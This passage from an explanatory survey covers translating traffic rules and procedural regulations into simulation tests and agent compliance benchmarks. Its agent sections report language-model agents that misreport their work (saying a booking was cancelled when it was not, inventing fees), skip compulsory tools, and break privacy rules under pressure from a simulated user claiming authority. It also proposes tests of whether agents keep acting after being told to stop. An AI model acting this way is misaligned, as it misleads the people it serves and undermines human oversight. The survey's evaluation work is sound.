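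Bruto da Costa and colleagues also propose using formal rules to search for deadlocks, in which the rules prohibit every available action. Four of their example rules can produce a deadlock when a car is on a one-way road with solid lines on both sides and a pedestrian in front. The car must not turn, change lanes, drive forward or reverse. It can wait for the pedestrian to leave, but if a fallen tree blocked the road, it would be stuck until someone removed the tree or gave permission to cross the line. The researchers demonstrated the method on example rules and did not run the scenarios on a driving system.

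### What recorded traffic cannot show

The most obvious gap in recorded traffic is rare events. If none of 2,500 vehicles makes a U-turn, the 3/n rule still allows for a rate of about one in 800, and each vehicle was in view for only a few seconds. Maierhofer and colleagues therefore built junction scenarios by hand, including one where a car runs a red light. These scenarios can show that a formula catches a violation, but not how often the violation happens.

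The recordings are also incomplete. Drone footage shows the positions of vehicles but not what each driver could see, so it can't directly show whether a car was visible for 0.72 seconds before cutting in. Vessels without a radio transmitter are missing from the marine data. Krasowski and Althoff also had to estimate positions between reports to obtain one every ten seconds, and these estimates may miss turns.

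Recorded drivers also cannot respond to a new system. Suppose an engineer replaces one car in a recording with an ADS, which brakes a second earlier than the original driver. The car behind continues on its recorded path and may run into the ADS, although a real driver would probably have slowed down. The replay is realistic only while the ADS drives much like the person it replaced. When it drives differently, the engineer has to simulate the other drivers too, and the verdict then depends on how closely they resemble real ones.

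## Experiments in translating rules into tests with language models

Encoding rules by hand is slow and requires both lawyers and engineers. Language models can read a clause and write a formula, a scenario file or a list of test cases in minutes. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that they do parts of this work well. Their mistakes are often hard to spot, because a test description with one wrong number reads just like a correct one.

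*PlannerForge* (2026) groups scenario generators by what they start from, such as a user's prompt, recorded traffic or a traffic rule. A generator that starts from a prompt succeeds if it produces an interesting situation, but one that starts from a rule has to produce the situation in which the rule applies and a verdict that agrees with the rule.

### Four kinds of translation error

UN Regulation 152, on automatic emergency braking, provides a simple example. In one of its tests, a car approaches a stationary car at 42 km/h. An unladen car must avoid contact, but a laden one may hit the other car at up to 10 km/h.

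| Error | Example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| The file does not run | The file places the car at a point that is not on the road map | Start the simulator |
| The scenario is implausible | The stationary car stands sideways across two lanes | Set limits on positions and speeds, or watch a replay |
| The scenario misses the clause | The car starts so close that it never reaches 42 km/h | Check the rule's conditions on the trace |
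| The oracle judges wrongly | The oracle allows an unladen car to hit at 10 km/h | Compare the oracle with the clause |

The last two errors are the most dangerous, since the simulation runs normally and ends with a verdict.

### Matching laws to situations

Before a model can write a test, it has to work out when a rule applies. Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, tested this step on Chinese traffic law. They divided four laws and a national standard into 310 provisions, each covering one kind of situation. They also built a taxonomy of 227 scenario tags, such as "/Road/Intersection/T-intersection", from ISO 34504, OpenDRIVE and OpenSCENARIO. They labelled each provision with the tags that apply to it, then asked a language model to do the same.

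The model is Qwen3-8B, a small language model from 2025. For each of the 70,370 pairs of a provision and a tag (310 provisions and 227 tags), it outputs yes or no for whether the provision describes a scenario with that tag. Recall is the share of correct tags that the model assigns, precision is the share of assigned tags that are correct, and the F1 score combines the two.

| Method | Recall | Precision | F1 |
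|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.956 | 0.193 | 0.304 |
| Fine-tuning on labelled provisions | 0.390 | 0.873 | 0.441 |
| Prompt with passages retrieved from the ISO categories | 0.925 | 0.397 | 0.513 |
| Prompt with a written definition of each tag | 0.918 | 0.715 | 0.764 |
| Learned anchor for each tag | 0.953 | 0.763 | 0.804 |

With the plain prompt, the model chose about four wrong tags for every correct one. It often tagged provisions that mention only traffic lights as "intersection" or "crosswalk", probably because these occur together on real roads. Fine-tuning instead made the model reject tags too often, because most tags don't apply to a given provision.

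An anchor is a set of 20 numerical vectors that the software adds to the question, in the same form in which the model represents pieces of text. Each tag has its own anchor. During training, the model stays fixed and only the anchors change, to minimise

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

summed over all pairs. Here y is 1 if the tag applies and 0 if it doesn't, and p is the probability that the model gives to "yes". Jian and colleagues trained the anchors on four fifths of the provisions and tested them on the rest, repeating this five times so that every provision served as a test.

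Much of the improvement came from explaining each tag to the model separately. Written definitions alone raised the F1 score to 0.764, while a single anchor shared by all tags scored only 0.260. A team without the data to train anchors could get most of the benefit by writing good definitions, although the definitions tested made the prompts 17 times as long.

Jian and colleagues' software applies a rule to a scenario only if the scenario has all of the rule's tags, so wrongly added tags and missing tags have different effects. If the language model wrongly adds "intersection" to a rule about red lights, the software doesn't apply the rule to scenarios with a light at a pedestrian crossing on a straight road. If the model leaves "work zone" off a rule for roadworks, the software applies the rule on every road.

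### Deriving duties and comparing their wording

Once the software has selected the provisions, the same model extracts what the vehicle must and must not do. It first uses expressions such as "should" and "not allowed" to classify the behaviour in each provision as mandatory or prohibited. It then separates the behaviour from the description of the situation. In a work zone, for example, slowing down may be mandatory and parking prohibited. Some rules depend on what other vehicles are doing, such as a ban on overtaking a car that is signalling left.

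Jian and colleagues tested this on 5,897 Chinese traffic scenarios, which they reduced to 896 combinations of tags. They wrote reference duties for each combination by hand and measured how closely the model's wording matched. The F1 score for shared words was 0.733 for mandatory behaviour and 0.772 for prohibited behaviour, compared with 0.364 and 0.390 for the best alternative methods. Scores for shared pairs of neighbouring words were lower, at 0.592 and 0.675.

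These scores are a weak substitute for running a test. If the reference is "do not overtake when the vehicle ahead signals a left turn" and the model writes "right" instead of "left", ten of the 11 words still match and the score is 0.91, but an oracle built from the sentence would enforce the wrong rule. A correct paraphrase with different words could score much lower. Jian and colleagues also used BERTScore, which uses another language model to compare meaning and so gives credit for paraphrases. It can still give a high score to a sentence with one crucial word wrong.

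Jian and colleagues obtained more direct evidence from a field test. They used their pipeline as a monitor in a national competition with 20 automated driving systems, which drove on real roads among simulated traffic. According to the monitor, 85% of the systems crossed or straddled lane markings illegally and more than half failed to give way properly. Experts confirmed the results, but if they reviewed only the violations that the monitor reported, they would not have found any that it missed.

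### Numbers scattered across a regulation

Numbers cause particular trouble because they often appear far from the clauses that use them. Zolfaghari, Petrovic and colleagues (2026), in *Think Inside the Chunk*, studied this in UN Regulation 152. They compiled 59 test descriptions by hand, covering stationary cars, moving cars and pedestrians, and asked language models to produce the same list. To write a test with a stationary car, a model has to combine a paragraph on the approach, another on the test speeds and a table that continues onto a second page.

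Many tools search a long document for passages that resemble the question and give the model only those passages. A table of speeds contains few of the words in the question, so the search can miss it. Zolfaghari and colleagues' tool, RegulaRAG, follows the regulation's cross-references and attaches tables to the paragraphs that mention them. The results for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o show how much this matters.

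| What the model received | F1, stationary car | F1, moving car | F1, pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| No text from the regulation | 22% | 97% | 100% |
| Passages found by ordinary search | 8% | 89% | 92% |
| Passages with their cross-references and tables | 77% | 97% | 100% |

The model did worse with incomplete passages than with none. Its success without any text suggests that it drew on parts of the regulation learned during training and on the worked example in each prompt. Its training would not cover a newly adopted amendment or a company's confidential standard. The figures come from single runs. RegulaRAG's score fell to as low as 82% when the researchers added other UN regulations to the document collection.

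The most common mistakes were wrong speeds and confusion between laden and unladen cars. These mistakes hardly lowered ordinary text similarity scores, which could stay around 0.95 even when the numbers were wrong. Zolfaghari and colleagues therefore extracted the numbers and load conditions from each description and deducted points for differences.

The paper's text and formula give different deductions for wrong numbers. In the text, each wrong number lowers the score by 0.2 points, which would always bring it below the pass mark of 0.9. Under the formula, one wrong number out of six might lower the score by only about 0.03, so a faulty test could still count as correct. Engineers using such a measure would do better to require every number to match.

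### From a rule to a formal requirement and a test case

A generated test is easier to check if the model first writes a formal requirement. Xue, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Explicating Tacit Regulatory Knowledge from LLMs to Auto-Formalize Requirements*, have language models design the formal language as well as use it. By "tacit" knowledge they mean what the models learned in training about how rules in a field usually work. Their framework, RAFT, uses GPT-5, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1, all from 2025, in seven steps:

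1. Each model reads regulations and existing test cases, then lists the elements that rules in the field contain, such as price, quantity and trading method. RAFT keeps those that at least two of the three models propose and groups the rarer ones under "Others".

2. Each model proposes a grammar for writing requirements. RAFT combines all three proposals, because leaving something out could make some rules impossible to express.

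3. The models propose conditions for a testable requirement, such as definite values and an observable result. RAFT again combines them.

4. Software inserts the grammar and the conditions into prompts.

5. A model rewrites each rule in the form "if these conditions hold, then this result follows". A syntax checker sends back anything that breaks the grammar.

6. A model checks each requirement against the conditions for testability and tries to repair it. Experts receive those it can't repair.

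7. An earlier tool, LLM4Fin, combines related requirements into scenarios and chooses test values, including values on either side of each limit.

The New York Stock Exchange, for example, defines a block as at least 10,000 shares or a quantity with a market value of at least $200,000. The tool can test the first limit with orders for 9,999 and 10,000 shares. But the published requirement calls the market value "Price". If the tool interprets this as the price of one share, it won't count an order for 9,000 shares at $30 as a block, even though the order is worth $270,000. The resulting test would fail trading software that handled the order correctly. A syntax checker can't detect this mistake, because the requirement follows the grammar.

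Xue and colleagues evaluated RAFT on the rules of six stock exchanges. They compared its test cases with anonymised test cases that financial companies had used.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Business scenarios covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three test engineers, average | 92.4% | 95.6% | 93.9% | 87.3% |
| RAFT | 90.6% | 93.2% | 91.7% | 86.5% |
| LLM4Fin alone | 68.6% | 71.9% | 68.1% | 73.2% |
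| Direct prompting of the three models | 16.4% | 38.1% | 21.9% | 35.5% |

Direct prompting used the same three models as RAFT, so the difference in results comes from the steps RAFT adds. When Xue and colleagues removed the list of elements and the grammar, the F1 score fell by 66.5%. Without the testability conditions, precision fell by 33.6%, because the models wrote tests for statements that can't be tested.

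RAFT also did well in the second field, road traffic, with an average F1 score of 92.7% and 87.2% of scenarios covered on the New Jersey driver manual and the traffic laws of China and Cambodia. For two standards on connecting power plants to the grid, its F1 score is 94.3% in the results section but 87.2% in the introduction. The lower figure is probably a slip, since it is the same as the coverage figure for road traffic.

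Xue and colleagues had no access to the trading software, so they never ran the financial tests. The comparison shows that RAFT generates much the same tests as practitioners write. If practitioners misread a rule and RAFT makes the same mistake, it counts as a success. Some of the similarity may also come from the existing test cases that RAFT used as examples. Its road-traffic output still consists of conditions and expected results, which someone has to turn into vehicles on a map.

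### Placing vehicles at the right time and distance

Lebioda, Zolfaghari and colleagues (2025), in *Are requirements really all you need?*, tested this later step. They extracted requirements from UN Regulation 152 by hand and had GPT-4o turn them into configuration files for the CARLA simulator. The model could call functions that measure distances on the road map, and it wrote Python code to position the vehicles. Automatic checks then examined each file. These are the results of 20 attempts at each task with the best prompts, which included worked examples:

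| Task | Average share of checks passed | Files with no errors |
|---|---|---|
| Place two cars | 95% | 65% |
| Place a car and a crossing pedestrian | 70% | 0% |
| Write the expected results | 100% | 100% |

In scenarios with two cars, the most common mistake was the distance between them. The regulation requires the test proper to begin at least four seconds before a possible collision, and the car to drive straight for at least two seconds before that. At 60 km/h, a car covers 100 metres in those six seconds. If it starts from rest and accelerates at 3 m/s², it needs another 46 metres to reach that speed. GPT-4o often left out the two seconds or the distance for speeding up. A car that starts 67 metres away has only enough distance for the four seconds, so it can't meet the requirement, even though the file runs and the scene looks normal.

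Pedestrian scenarios are harder because the pedestrian and the car must reach the same point at the same time. A pedestrian who starts four metres from the car's path and walks at 5 km/h reaches it in 2.9 seconds, so a car travelling at 60 km/h must be 48 metres away when the pedestrian sets off. A half-second timing error shifts the meeting point by eight metres. GPT-4o produced valid code in 70% of attempts, but never got every detail right.

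*AI-Based End-to-End Automotive Design and Software Development for SDVs* (Petrovic and Knoll, October 2026) still lists timing and spatial reasoning as major challenges. But its figures for these tasks are the ones from 2025, so they describe GPT-4o, not current models. Its results for newer models cover other tasks, such as finding and correcting faulty sequences of events in driver-assistance software, which GPT-5 did in up to 100% of cases.

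Even a stronger model does not need to do this arithmetic, because an engineer can write and test one function that calculates the starting distance from the speed, the two time limits and the acceleration. The model then only has to extract those four numbers from the regulation, and a person can check them against it in a minute.

### Scenario code from a fixed template

Ordinary software can also write the final file. Petrovic and Knoll tested this on models of engineering systems, which engineers store in a complicated file format. When language models wrote this format directly, at most 20% of the files were valid, even after manual repair. Every file was valid when the language models instead wrote a simpler list of objects and a compiler turned it into the final file. However, about 7% of what GPT-4o wrote had the wrong meaning.

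Safa, Jiang and Zheng (2026), in *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL*, use the same division of labour for traffic scenarios. Their pipeline starts with crash reports from an American database, each with a written summary and a sketch, and takes its oracle from California's traffic rules. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, fills in a form with the weather, the road layout, the vehicles' relative positions and the rules broken. A second prompt has the model check its answers against the report. A template then converts the form into the scenario language Scenic and replaces fixed values with ranges, so a speed of 10 m/s becomes 8–12 m/s.

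Safa and colleagues compared 50 forms completed by a language model with versions written by people. The model described the weather and the road correctly every time, and it was 97% to 98% accurate on the vehicles' behaviour and the broken rules. The pipeline generated 2,000 variants of each scenario. Two people rated a sample of 20, and for two of the road layouts, more than 80% of their ratings indicated a full match with the original report.

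The template also has default values for details that the report omits. If the report doesn't specify a direction, the other vehicle comes from the opposite direction, which Safa and colleagues consider the riskiest case. Defaults ensure that the file will run, but the simulated accident may differ from the reported one. *Bug2Scenario* (2026), a tool that creates new tests from known software faults, instead rejects any proposal with missing fields. Rejection is safer for a test that has to represent a clause, since someone then has to look up the missing value.

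When Safa and colleagues ran the scenarios with the open-source driving software Autoware, they consistently got the same violations as in the original reports. This confirms that the scenarios reproduce the crashes, but it is weaker evidence of faults in Autoware. In one of the crashes, a driver fell asleep and drifted across the centre line into an oncoming car. If Autoware drives the oncoming car, an oracle that checks only whether a vehicle crossed the line will report a violation however well Autoware behaves. The oracle therefore also has to record which vehicle broke the rule.

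### Tests that never reach the rule

*STADA* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) describes a test generator built to avoid runs in which a rule's condition never comes true. The generator uses rules that people have already written in temporal logic and involves no language model. One rule requires a car overtaking a bicycle to keep a safe distance until the car is in front. A test of this rule therefore has to start with the car a safe distance behind the bicycle and have it pass later.

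For each rule, the generator lists the arrangements of vehicles that can satisfy the rule's condition, builds a starting scene for each, and plans routes that should bring the condition about. On the most detailed measure, it covered more than twice as many of these possibilities as the best of three other methods. It also matched that method's coverage with a sixth as many simulations. A team that generates scenarios with a language model could use the same measure to check how many of its tests meet the condition.

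*LLM-Based Semantic Modeling and Cooperative Evolutionary Fuzzing for Traffic Violation Scenario Generation* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines a language model with a search program. The model first describes the moment at which a driver would break a given traffic law, then converts the description into conditions for the scenario. The search program varies the details until the driving software Apollo breaks the law in simulation. It handles similar laws together. For example, running a yellow light and running a red light both involve crossing the same stop line. The method produced violations of all ten laws tested, in an average of 5.1 minutes each. The best earlier method produced violations of nine, in an average of 9.0 minutes each.

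These results depend on the oracle. One law forbids vehicles to enter a crossing while a pedestrian is using it. The paper's combined formula counts a violation if a crossing exists, a pedestrian is walking and the vehicle is moving on the crossing. It omits the condition that the pedestrian must be on the crossing, which Liu and colleagues include when they first explain the rule. Read literally, the formula would count a violation if the vehicle drove over the crossing while someone walked along the pavement nearby. A search for violations tends to find such gaps because they are easier to reach than real mistakes by the driving software.

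### What people still had to do

Every study relied on people for reference answers, corrections or both.

| Study | Models and year of release | Errors measured | Human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lebioda and colleagues | GPT-4o (2024) | File does not run; scenario misses the clause; wrong oracle | Extract the requirements, write the checks and worked examples |
| Zolfaghari and colleagues | GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 (2024); DeepSeek-chat, version not fixed | Wrong test conditions and limits, on paper only | Write 59 reference tests |
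| Xue and colleagues | GPT-5, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | Missing or wrong tests, on paper only | Review all tests, handle rules the models could not repair |
| Safa and colleagues | GPT-4o mini (2024) | Implausible scenario; wrong broken rule; some checks of the oracle in simulation | Write 50 reference forms, rate scenarios, count violations |
| Jian and colleagues | Qwen3-8B (2025) | Rule matched to the wrong situation; wrong wording of duties | Label 310 provisions, write reference duties, confirm field results |

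In the study by Xue and colleagues, experts needed about an hour to correct RAFT's output, and the whole process took 2.5 hours, compared with 5.7 hours for writing the tests from scratch. With direct prompting, the review alone took two to four hours because the experts had to remove many wrong tests.

Reviewers need to use that hour to check details, because the mistakes in these studies were mostly small changes to otherwise correct text, such as a wrong speed, a missing condition or "price" instead of "market value". A reviewer who reads only the generated test will probably find it convincing, so it is better to put each number and condition next to the words in the regulation that it came from.

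Newer models will probably make fewer of these mistakes, especially in arithmetic and in following cross-references, but they can't settle questions that the regulation leaves open, such as which edge of the lane marking counts in the EU cut-in clause. A model that writes a precise test has to choose an answer, and its output should mark that choice as an assumption so that the engineer and the approval authority can decide whether to accept it.

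## Compliance suites run on software agents

Written procedures also govern office work, such as handling a bank dispute or ordering equipment. Companies increasingly give this work to language-model agents, which read requests and use software tools to look up or change records. In a compliance test of such an agent, the scenario is a request from a customer or colleague, and the trace is the resulting messages and tool calls. The test doesn't require simulating tyres or cameras, but the oracle is still hard to write because many rules concern the steps an agent takes rather than the result it reaches.

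### How a correct result can hide a broken procedure

*CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Regulation E, a US rule on electronic payments. When a customer orally reports an unauthorised payment, a bank that wants written confirmation has to say so at the time and provide an address. If two agents file the same dispute but only one gives the customer this information, the bank's records are identical afterwards, so an oracle that checks only the records passes both agents.

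The widely used benchmark τ-bench has this weakness. It simulates customer service for a shop and an airline, and scores agents mainly on the final state of the database. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) ran three models on it and examined the full traces with four comparisons.

| What the oracle compares | Example of a violation |
|---|---|
| The policy and the agent's actions | The agent refunds a ticket that is not refundable |
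| The policy and the agent's statements about it | The agent invents a fee |
| The data retrieved and the data reported | The agent quotes the wrong price |
| The actions claimed and the actions taken | The agent says it has cancelled a booking but never did |

Depending on the model and the type of task, 27% to 78% of the reported successes contained a violation. The count also includes runs where the agent ignored a customer's preference or left a question unanswered, so not all of them broke a rule. GPT-5 judged the traces, including its own. When Cao and colleagues reviewed 131 cases by hand, they also found faults in the benchmark, such as runs that succeeded only because of quirks in the simulated customer.

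Violations also differ in importance. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined runs with perfect scores on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. In 11 instances, an agent skipped the compulsory calculator tool and did the arithmetic itself, for example adding $248 and $259 to get $507. That sum was right, but an agent working this way could get another one wrong. In 449 instances, an agent messaged the customer and called a tool in the same turn, which the protocol forbids but which need not affect the customer. A single violation rate that combines such cases with missing legal notices is hard to interpret.

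### From a manual to checks on a trace

Procedural manuals can exceed 50 pages, so writing the checks by hand takes a long time. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) uses the language model GPT-5.4 to translate each passage twice, once into a list of checks on the agent's trace and once into a model of how the procedure works. A logic solver then searches for traces on which the two disagree.

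Their example is a manual for ordering office hardware. If an item is in stock, staff assign a warehouse picker to fetch it. If it is out of stock, they may have to look for a refurbished unit in an older portal before ordering a new one. The method turns this into a test in seven steps:

1. Build a graph of the manual. Software splits the text into passages, and the language model adds links between passages that refer to each other.

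2. Sample a few passages. The program favours those it has used least, so that the tests gradually cover the whole manual.

3. Write a scenario. Maya Torres at Lake Union Studio needs one Dell monitor. Her request is pending and nobody has created a purchase order. The monitor is in stock, but the agent can learn this only by calling a tool.

4. Write the checks. The agent must check the inventory and assign a picker, and it must not create a purchase order.

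5. Write the world model separately from the same passages. For each tool, it states what must be true before a call and what the call changes. An agent may assign a picker only after it has checked the inventory.

6. Search for a disagreement. The solver found a trace in which the agent assigns the picker first and checks the inventory second. Both compulsory calls occur, so the trace satisfies the checks, but it violates the world model.

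7. Repair the faulty part. The language model decided that the checks were incomplete and added the rule that the inventory check must come before the assignment. The solver then searches again, for up to five rounds.

In symbols, the solver looks for a trace that satisfies

C ∧ E ∧ ¬P

where C is the set of checks, P is the set of conditions that must hold before each call the checks mention, and E is the rest of the world model, including the effects of the calls. Unlike a search in a simulator, this one is exhaustive. If the solver finds no such trace, there is none of up to 16 calls, the limit that Anand and colleagues chose.

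A second search looks for checks that are too strict. For each check, the solver tries to find a trace that the world model allows and that violates only that check. The language model then decides whether to delete the check.

The language for writing checks has two versions of an ordering rule. Under "after", an agent may assign a picker only if it has already checked the inventory, so an agent that does nothing also passes. Under "follows", the agent must make both calls, in that order. Once the checks are final, software can grade any trace without a language model, so the same trace always gets the same verdict.

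### How many tests survived and how agents did

The pipeline generated 703 tests from six manuals, which cover hardware and travel, aircraft cabin safety, a video game in which the player works as a doctor, and the airline, retail and telecommunications policies of τ²-bench. Of these tests, 297 passed both searches. The other 406, or 58%, would have needed human repair or more automatic rounds. Anand and colleagues built an interface for such repairs but discarded these tests instead. They inspected the remaining 297 by hand, removed 12, which left 285, and edited the checks in some of those.

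Discarding the unresolved tests makes the suite cleaner but probably easier. The researchers observed that most such conflicts came from ambiguous passages in the manual, so the suite has fewer tests of rules that people would also disagree about.

Six small or medium-sized models attempted every task five times. On the telecommunications tasks, GPT-5.4 mini passed 57% of its attempts. It solved 71% of the tasks at least once but only 45% all five times. The last figure is the most relevant for a compulsory procedure, since a bank cannot accept an agent that gives a required notice only most of the time.

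Agents mostly failed by leaving steps out. Of 10,895 failed checks, 76% involved a missing call, 20% a forbidden call and 2% calls in the wrong order. In one retail task, a customer wants to swap an item in an order that can no longer be changed. Qwen3.6, the strongest model overall, looked up the customer, the order and both items, and made no change. Two smaller models looked up the order and immediately tried to modify it, in all five attempts. An oracle that checked only the final database might pass the smaller models too if the shop's software rejected the change.

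### Mistakes that both translations share

The solver can detect an error only if the two translations differ. In this suite the same language model wrote both from the same passages, so a misreading could easily appear in both. Anand and colleagues report finding no case in which the model had invented the same thing in both translations. By the 3/n rule, no cases in 297 tests would put the rate below about 1%, provided the inspectors would have recognised every case.

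However, their published examples contain shared omissions. In the video game's manual, a diabetic patient needs insulin or a food high in glucose, "for example, Cookies". The sampler had not selected another passage that lists more such foods, including cake, so the resulting check accepted only cookies and would have failed an agent that served cake. The solver could not detect the omission, and the researchers corrected the check by hand.

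Another published test concerns a laptop that is in stock. The test requires the agent to assign a picker, but not to check the inventory first. The world model requires the laptop to be in stock, but doesn't require the agent to know that it is. An agent that simply guessed the laptop was in stock would therefore pass, although the pipeline treated the same omission as an error in the case of Maya Torres's monitor and repaired it.

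In a third test, a patient has a faint glow, which according to the manual indicates radiation poisoning and calls for anti-radiation medication. The checks printed in the paper instead require the agent to prescribe bed rest. This could be a printing mistake. If it isn't, the test fails every agent that follows the manual, and neither the solver nor the human inspection caught the error.

Using a different language model for the second translation would probably catch more random errors. It would not help when the sampled passages are incomplete or the manual itself has a gap. The hardware manual, for instance, has one rule for delivery times under seven days and another for those over seven days, but none for exactly seven. Two faithful translations would agree, and both would leave that case unresolved. To find such problems, a person has to compare the checks with the whole manual, not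 just the passages given to the model.

### Rules taken from regulations

To build the CXBench benchmark, Yu and colleagues extracted 55 legal obligations from regulatory texts and merged duplicates, which left 53 rule cards. Each card links a clause to the situation where it applies, the behaviour it requires and the evidence a trace should contain. For the Regulation E example, the evidence is a message with the bank's requirement and the address.

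The card also has to specify when the message must come. The regulation requires the message when the customer makes the report, but CXBench checks only that it comes before the agent asks the customer to confirm a draft of the dispute. An agent that asks ten other questions first would still pass. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this checkpoint is their own choice.

The suite has 120 tasks, 20 in each of six fields. Another language model plays the customer. Software checks the outcome, the order of steps and the use of tools. A language model judges the wording, such as whether the agent promised a result it could not guarantee. A run passes on procedure only if it passes both the software's procedural checks and the judge's. Seven models each attempted every task once, for a total of 840 runs.

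| Field | Correct outcome | Correct outcome and procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 94% | 6% |
| Government benefits | 84% | 4% |
| Insurance | 81% | 18% |
| Utilities | 76% | 26% |
| Telecommunications | 67% | 26% |
| Healthcare | 14% | 2% |
| All | 69% | 14% |

Four out of five runs with a correct outcome failed on procedure. The best model, GLM-5.1, passed on both outcome and procedure in 22% of its runs. DeepSeek V4 Flash achieved the correct outcome as often as GLM-5.1 but passed on both in only 13% of its runs, so a ranking by outcome alone would have hidden the difference.

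The size of the gap depends partly on how strict the oracle is, because a single failed item fails the whole run, even if the judge rates it as minor. Of the 466 runs with a correct outcome and a failed procedure, 329 failed only because of the judge. A software engineer reviewed 120 traces and agreed with the judge on 88% of them. The judge passed 33 of the traces and the engineer passed 27, so an overly harsh judge probably doesn't explain the low scores. However, the same traces were also used to refine the judge, which may have raised the agreement.

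It is less certain whether the rule cards represent the law correctly. Three senior software engineers reviewed them, but Yu and colleagues state that this was not independent legal validation. Some rules are not law. One insurance rule, which comes from company practice, requires the agent to read a summary of the policy before checking whether the caller may report a claim. Agents broke this rule in 47 of the 466 runs. Without it, one model would have passed 24 tasks instead of 18.

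CXBench also shows how an oracle can measure the wrong thing. Normally the agent only prepares a draft, and the software submits it once the customer has confirmed. When the researchers let GPT-5.4 submit drafts itself, the share of runs that passed both parts fell from 21% to 0.8%, but the oracle still contained the rule that agents must not submit anything themselves. After the researchers removed the checks on submission, the share was 18%, which is not reliably different from 21%. The drop to 0.8% is therefore not strong evidence for keeping control of submission away from the agent.

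### Regenerating the test from the rule

*Beyond Goodhart's Law* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the rules fixed and generates new surroundings for every test to prevent agents from relying on memorised answers. Its benchmark, MAC-Bench, takes its rules from privacy laws in the EU and China, the EU's AI Act and several catalogues of security practice. A language model divides these texts into 847 "atomic rules", each specific enough for a program to check.

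Other language models then write a task that is harder to complete while following the rule, such as a request for a salary report from someone who claims to be the chief executive and needs it at once. They also build a working environment of databases, files and web services. Table names and data change with each test, so an agent cannot pass by remembering which table to query, though it could still recognise the style of a test. The researchers produced 20,640 tests from 4,128 scenarios.

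An auditor program or a language model then checks the trace against the rules that apply. Each rule r has a weight w_r for its severity, and v_r is 1 if the agent broke it and 0 otherwise. The violation score of a run is

Σ w_r v_r / Σ w_r

and the compliance rate is one minus the average of this score over all runs. If three rules with weights 5, 3 and 2 apply and the agent breaks only the first, the run counts as 50% compliant.

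GPT-5's compliance rate was 99% without pressure, 40% when the simulated user claimed authority, and 35% under pressure from both authority and urgency. Under both pressures, it completed 98% of the tasks. The highest compliance rate among the 12 models in that condition was 52%, for Claude 3, which completed 91%. These are older models, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones, but they show how much a result can depend on the way the simulated user asks.

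The compliance rate was also higher for GPT-4o working alone (72%) than for a hierarchy of agents that divided the task (39%). Zhao and colleagues suggest that no agent in the hierarchy treated the whole policy as its responsibility, but this remains a hypothesis because the two set-ups also had different instructions.

The benchmark's combined score, which is 35% for GPT-5, is the success rate multiplied by the compliance rate. This can differ from the share of runs that were both successful and compliant. If half of an agent's runs succeeded but broke every rule, and the other half failed but obeyed them all, its combined score would be 25% even though no run achieved both. CXBench avoids this problem by checking each run for both success and compliance, then counting the runs that achieved both.

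Regeneration also carries any mistake in a rule into every test based on it. There are about 24 tests for every atomic rule, and they will all be wrong in the same way if the language model misread the relevant clause of the privacy law at the start. Lawyers can feasibly check 847 rules against their sources, but not 20,640 tests.

### What suites based on AI regulation leave untested

*EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents break EU law when a user makes an ordinary request that can be carried out legally or illegally. The researchers wrote 60 requests about data protection, discrimination, copyright, competition, consumer protection and scientific misconduct, and used software to rephrase them into 600. An oracle checks the values the agent passes to its tools against a list of illegal values, each tied to a cited law. The best of seven models, Gemini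 2.5 Flash, acted legally in 55% of the counted runs. Adding the text of the relevant law to its instructions made almost no difference.

The oracle checks only the agent's first response, so it cannot test a procedure with several steps. Lichkovski and colleagues also excluded every run in which the agent didn't call the necessary tool, which removed about 70% of the runs in the worst category. If an agent declined to act because the action would be illegal, that run would have been excluded instead of counted as compliant.

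*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, tests language models as assessors and runs no system. A language model wrote its 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional systems that the AI Act would class as high-risk, such as software for credit scoring or supervising exams. Three people with legal training rated how likely each system was to comply with one article of the Act, on a scale from 1 to 5. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within one point of the median rating on all but seven excerpts. Other models were more lenient, and o3-mini gave a higher rating than the experts on 54% of excerpts.

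The experts agreed only moderately with each other, and they rated one credit-scoring excerpt 1, 5 and 5. Even perfect agreement between a model and the experts would show only that the model assesses documents as lawyers do. If a manufacturer describes a working stop button but the real one fails, an assessor who sees only the description may rate the system as compliant, while a test run would expose the fault.

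Some suites test knowledge of the law instead. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) asked eight assistants 110 questions about the AI Act and found that purpose-built assistants were not necessarily better than general ones. The test with the law in the instructions showed that an agent can know a rule and still not follow it. COMPL-AI is closer to a behavioural test. It maps requirements of the Act to measurable benchmarks for language models, according to *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026).

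These suites leave much of the AI Act untested. AIReg-Bench covers five articles on high-risk systems, but not those on technical documentation and on information for the organisations that use a system. It also omits the duties for general-purpose models and the European technical standards that will specify the Act's requirements in detail. Those standards were still in preparation when Marino and colleagues wrote. MAC-Bench uses the Act as a source, but its breakdown of results by field has no separate figure for the Act.

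Some of the five articles could become tests on a trace:

| Duty in the AI Act | A possible test |
|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) and data governance (Article 10) | Mostly none; an auditor examines the processes |
| Record-keeping (Article 12) | Compare the system's own log with an independent recording |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Tell the agent to stop in the middle of a task and look for later tool calls |
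| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Make a tool return errors and check what the agent does next |

The test for human oversight would need a time limit, because a call the agent has already sent may finish after the order to stop. It would also need a rule for half-completed work, since stopping between two bank transfers could leave the records in a worse state than finishing both. The last test in the table concerns resilience, and none of the behavioural suites described here scores an agent on whether it recovers after a tool fails.

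## Fault and disturbance experiments that test recovery

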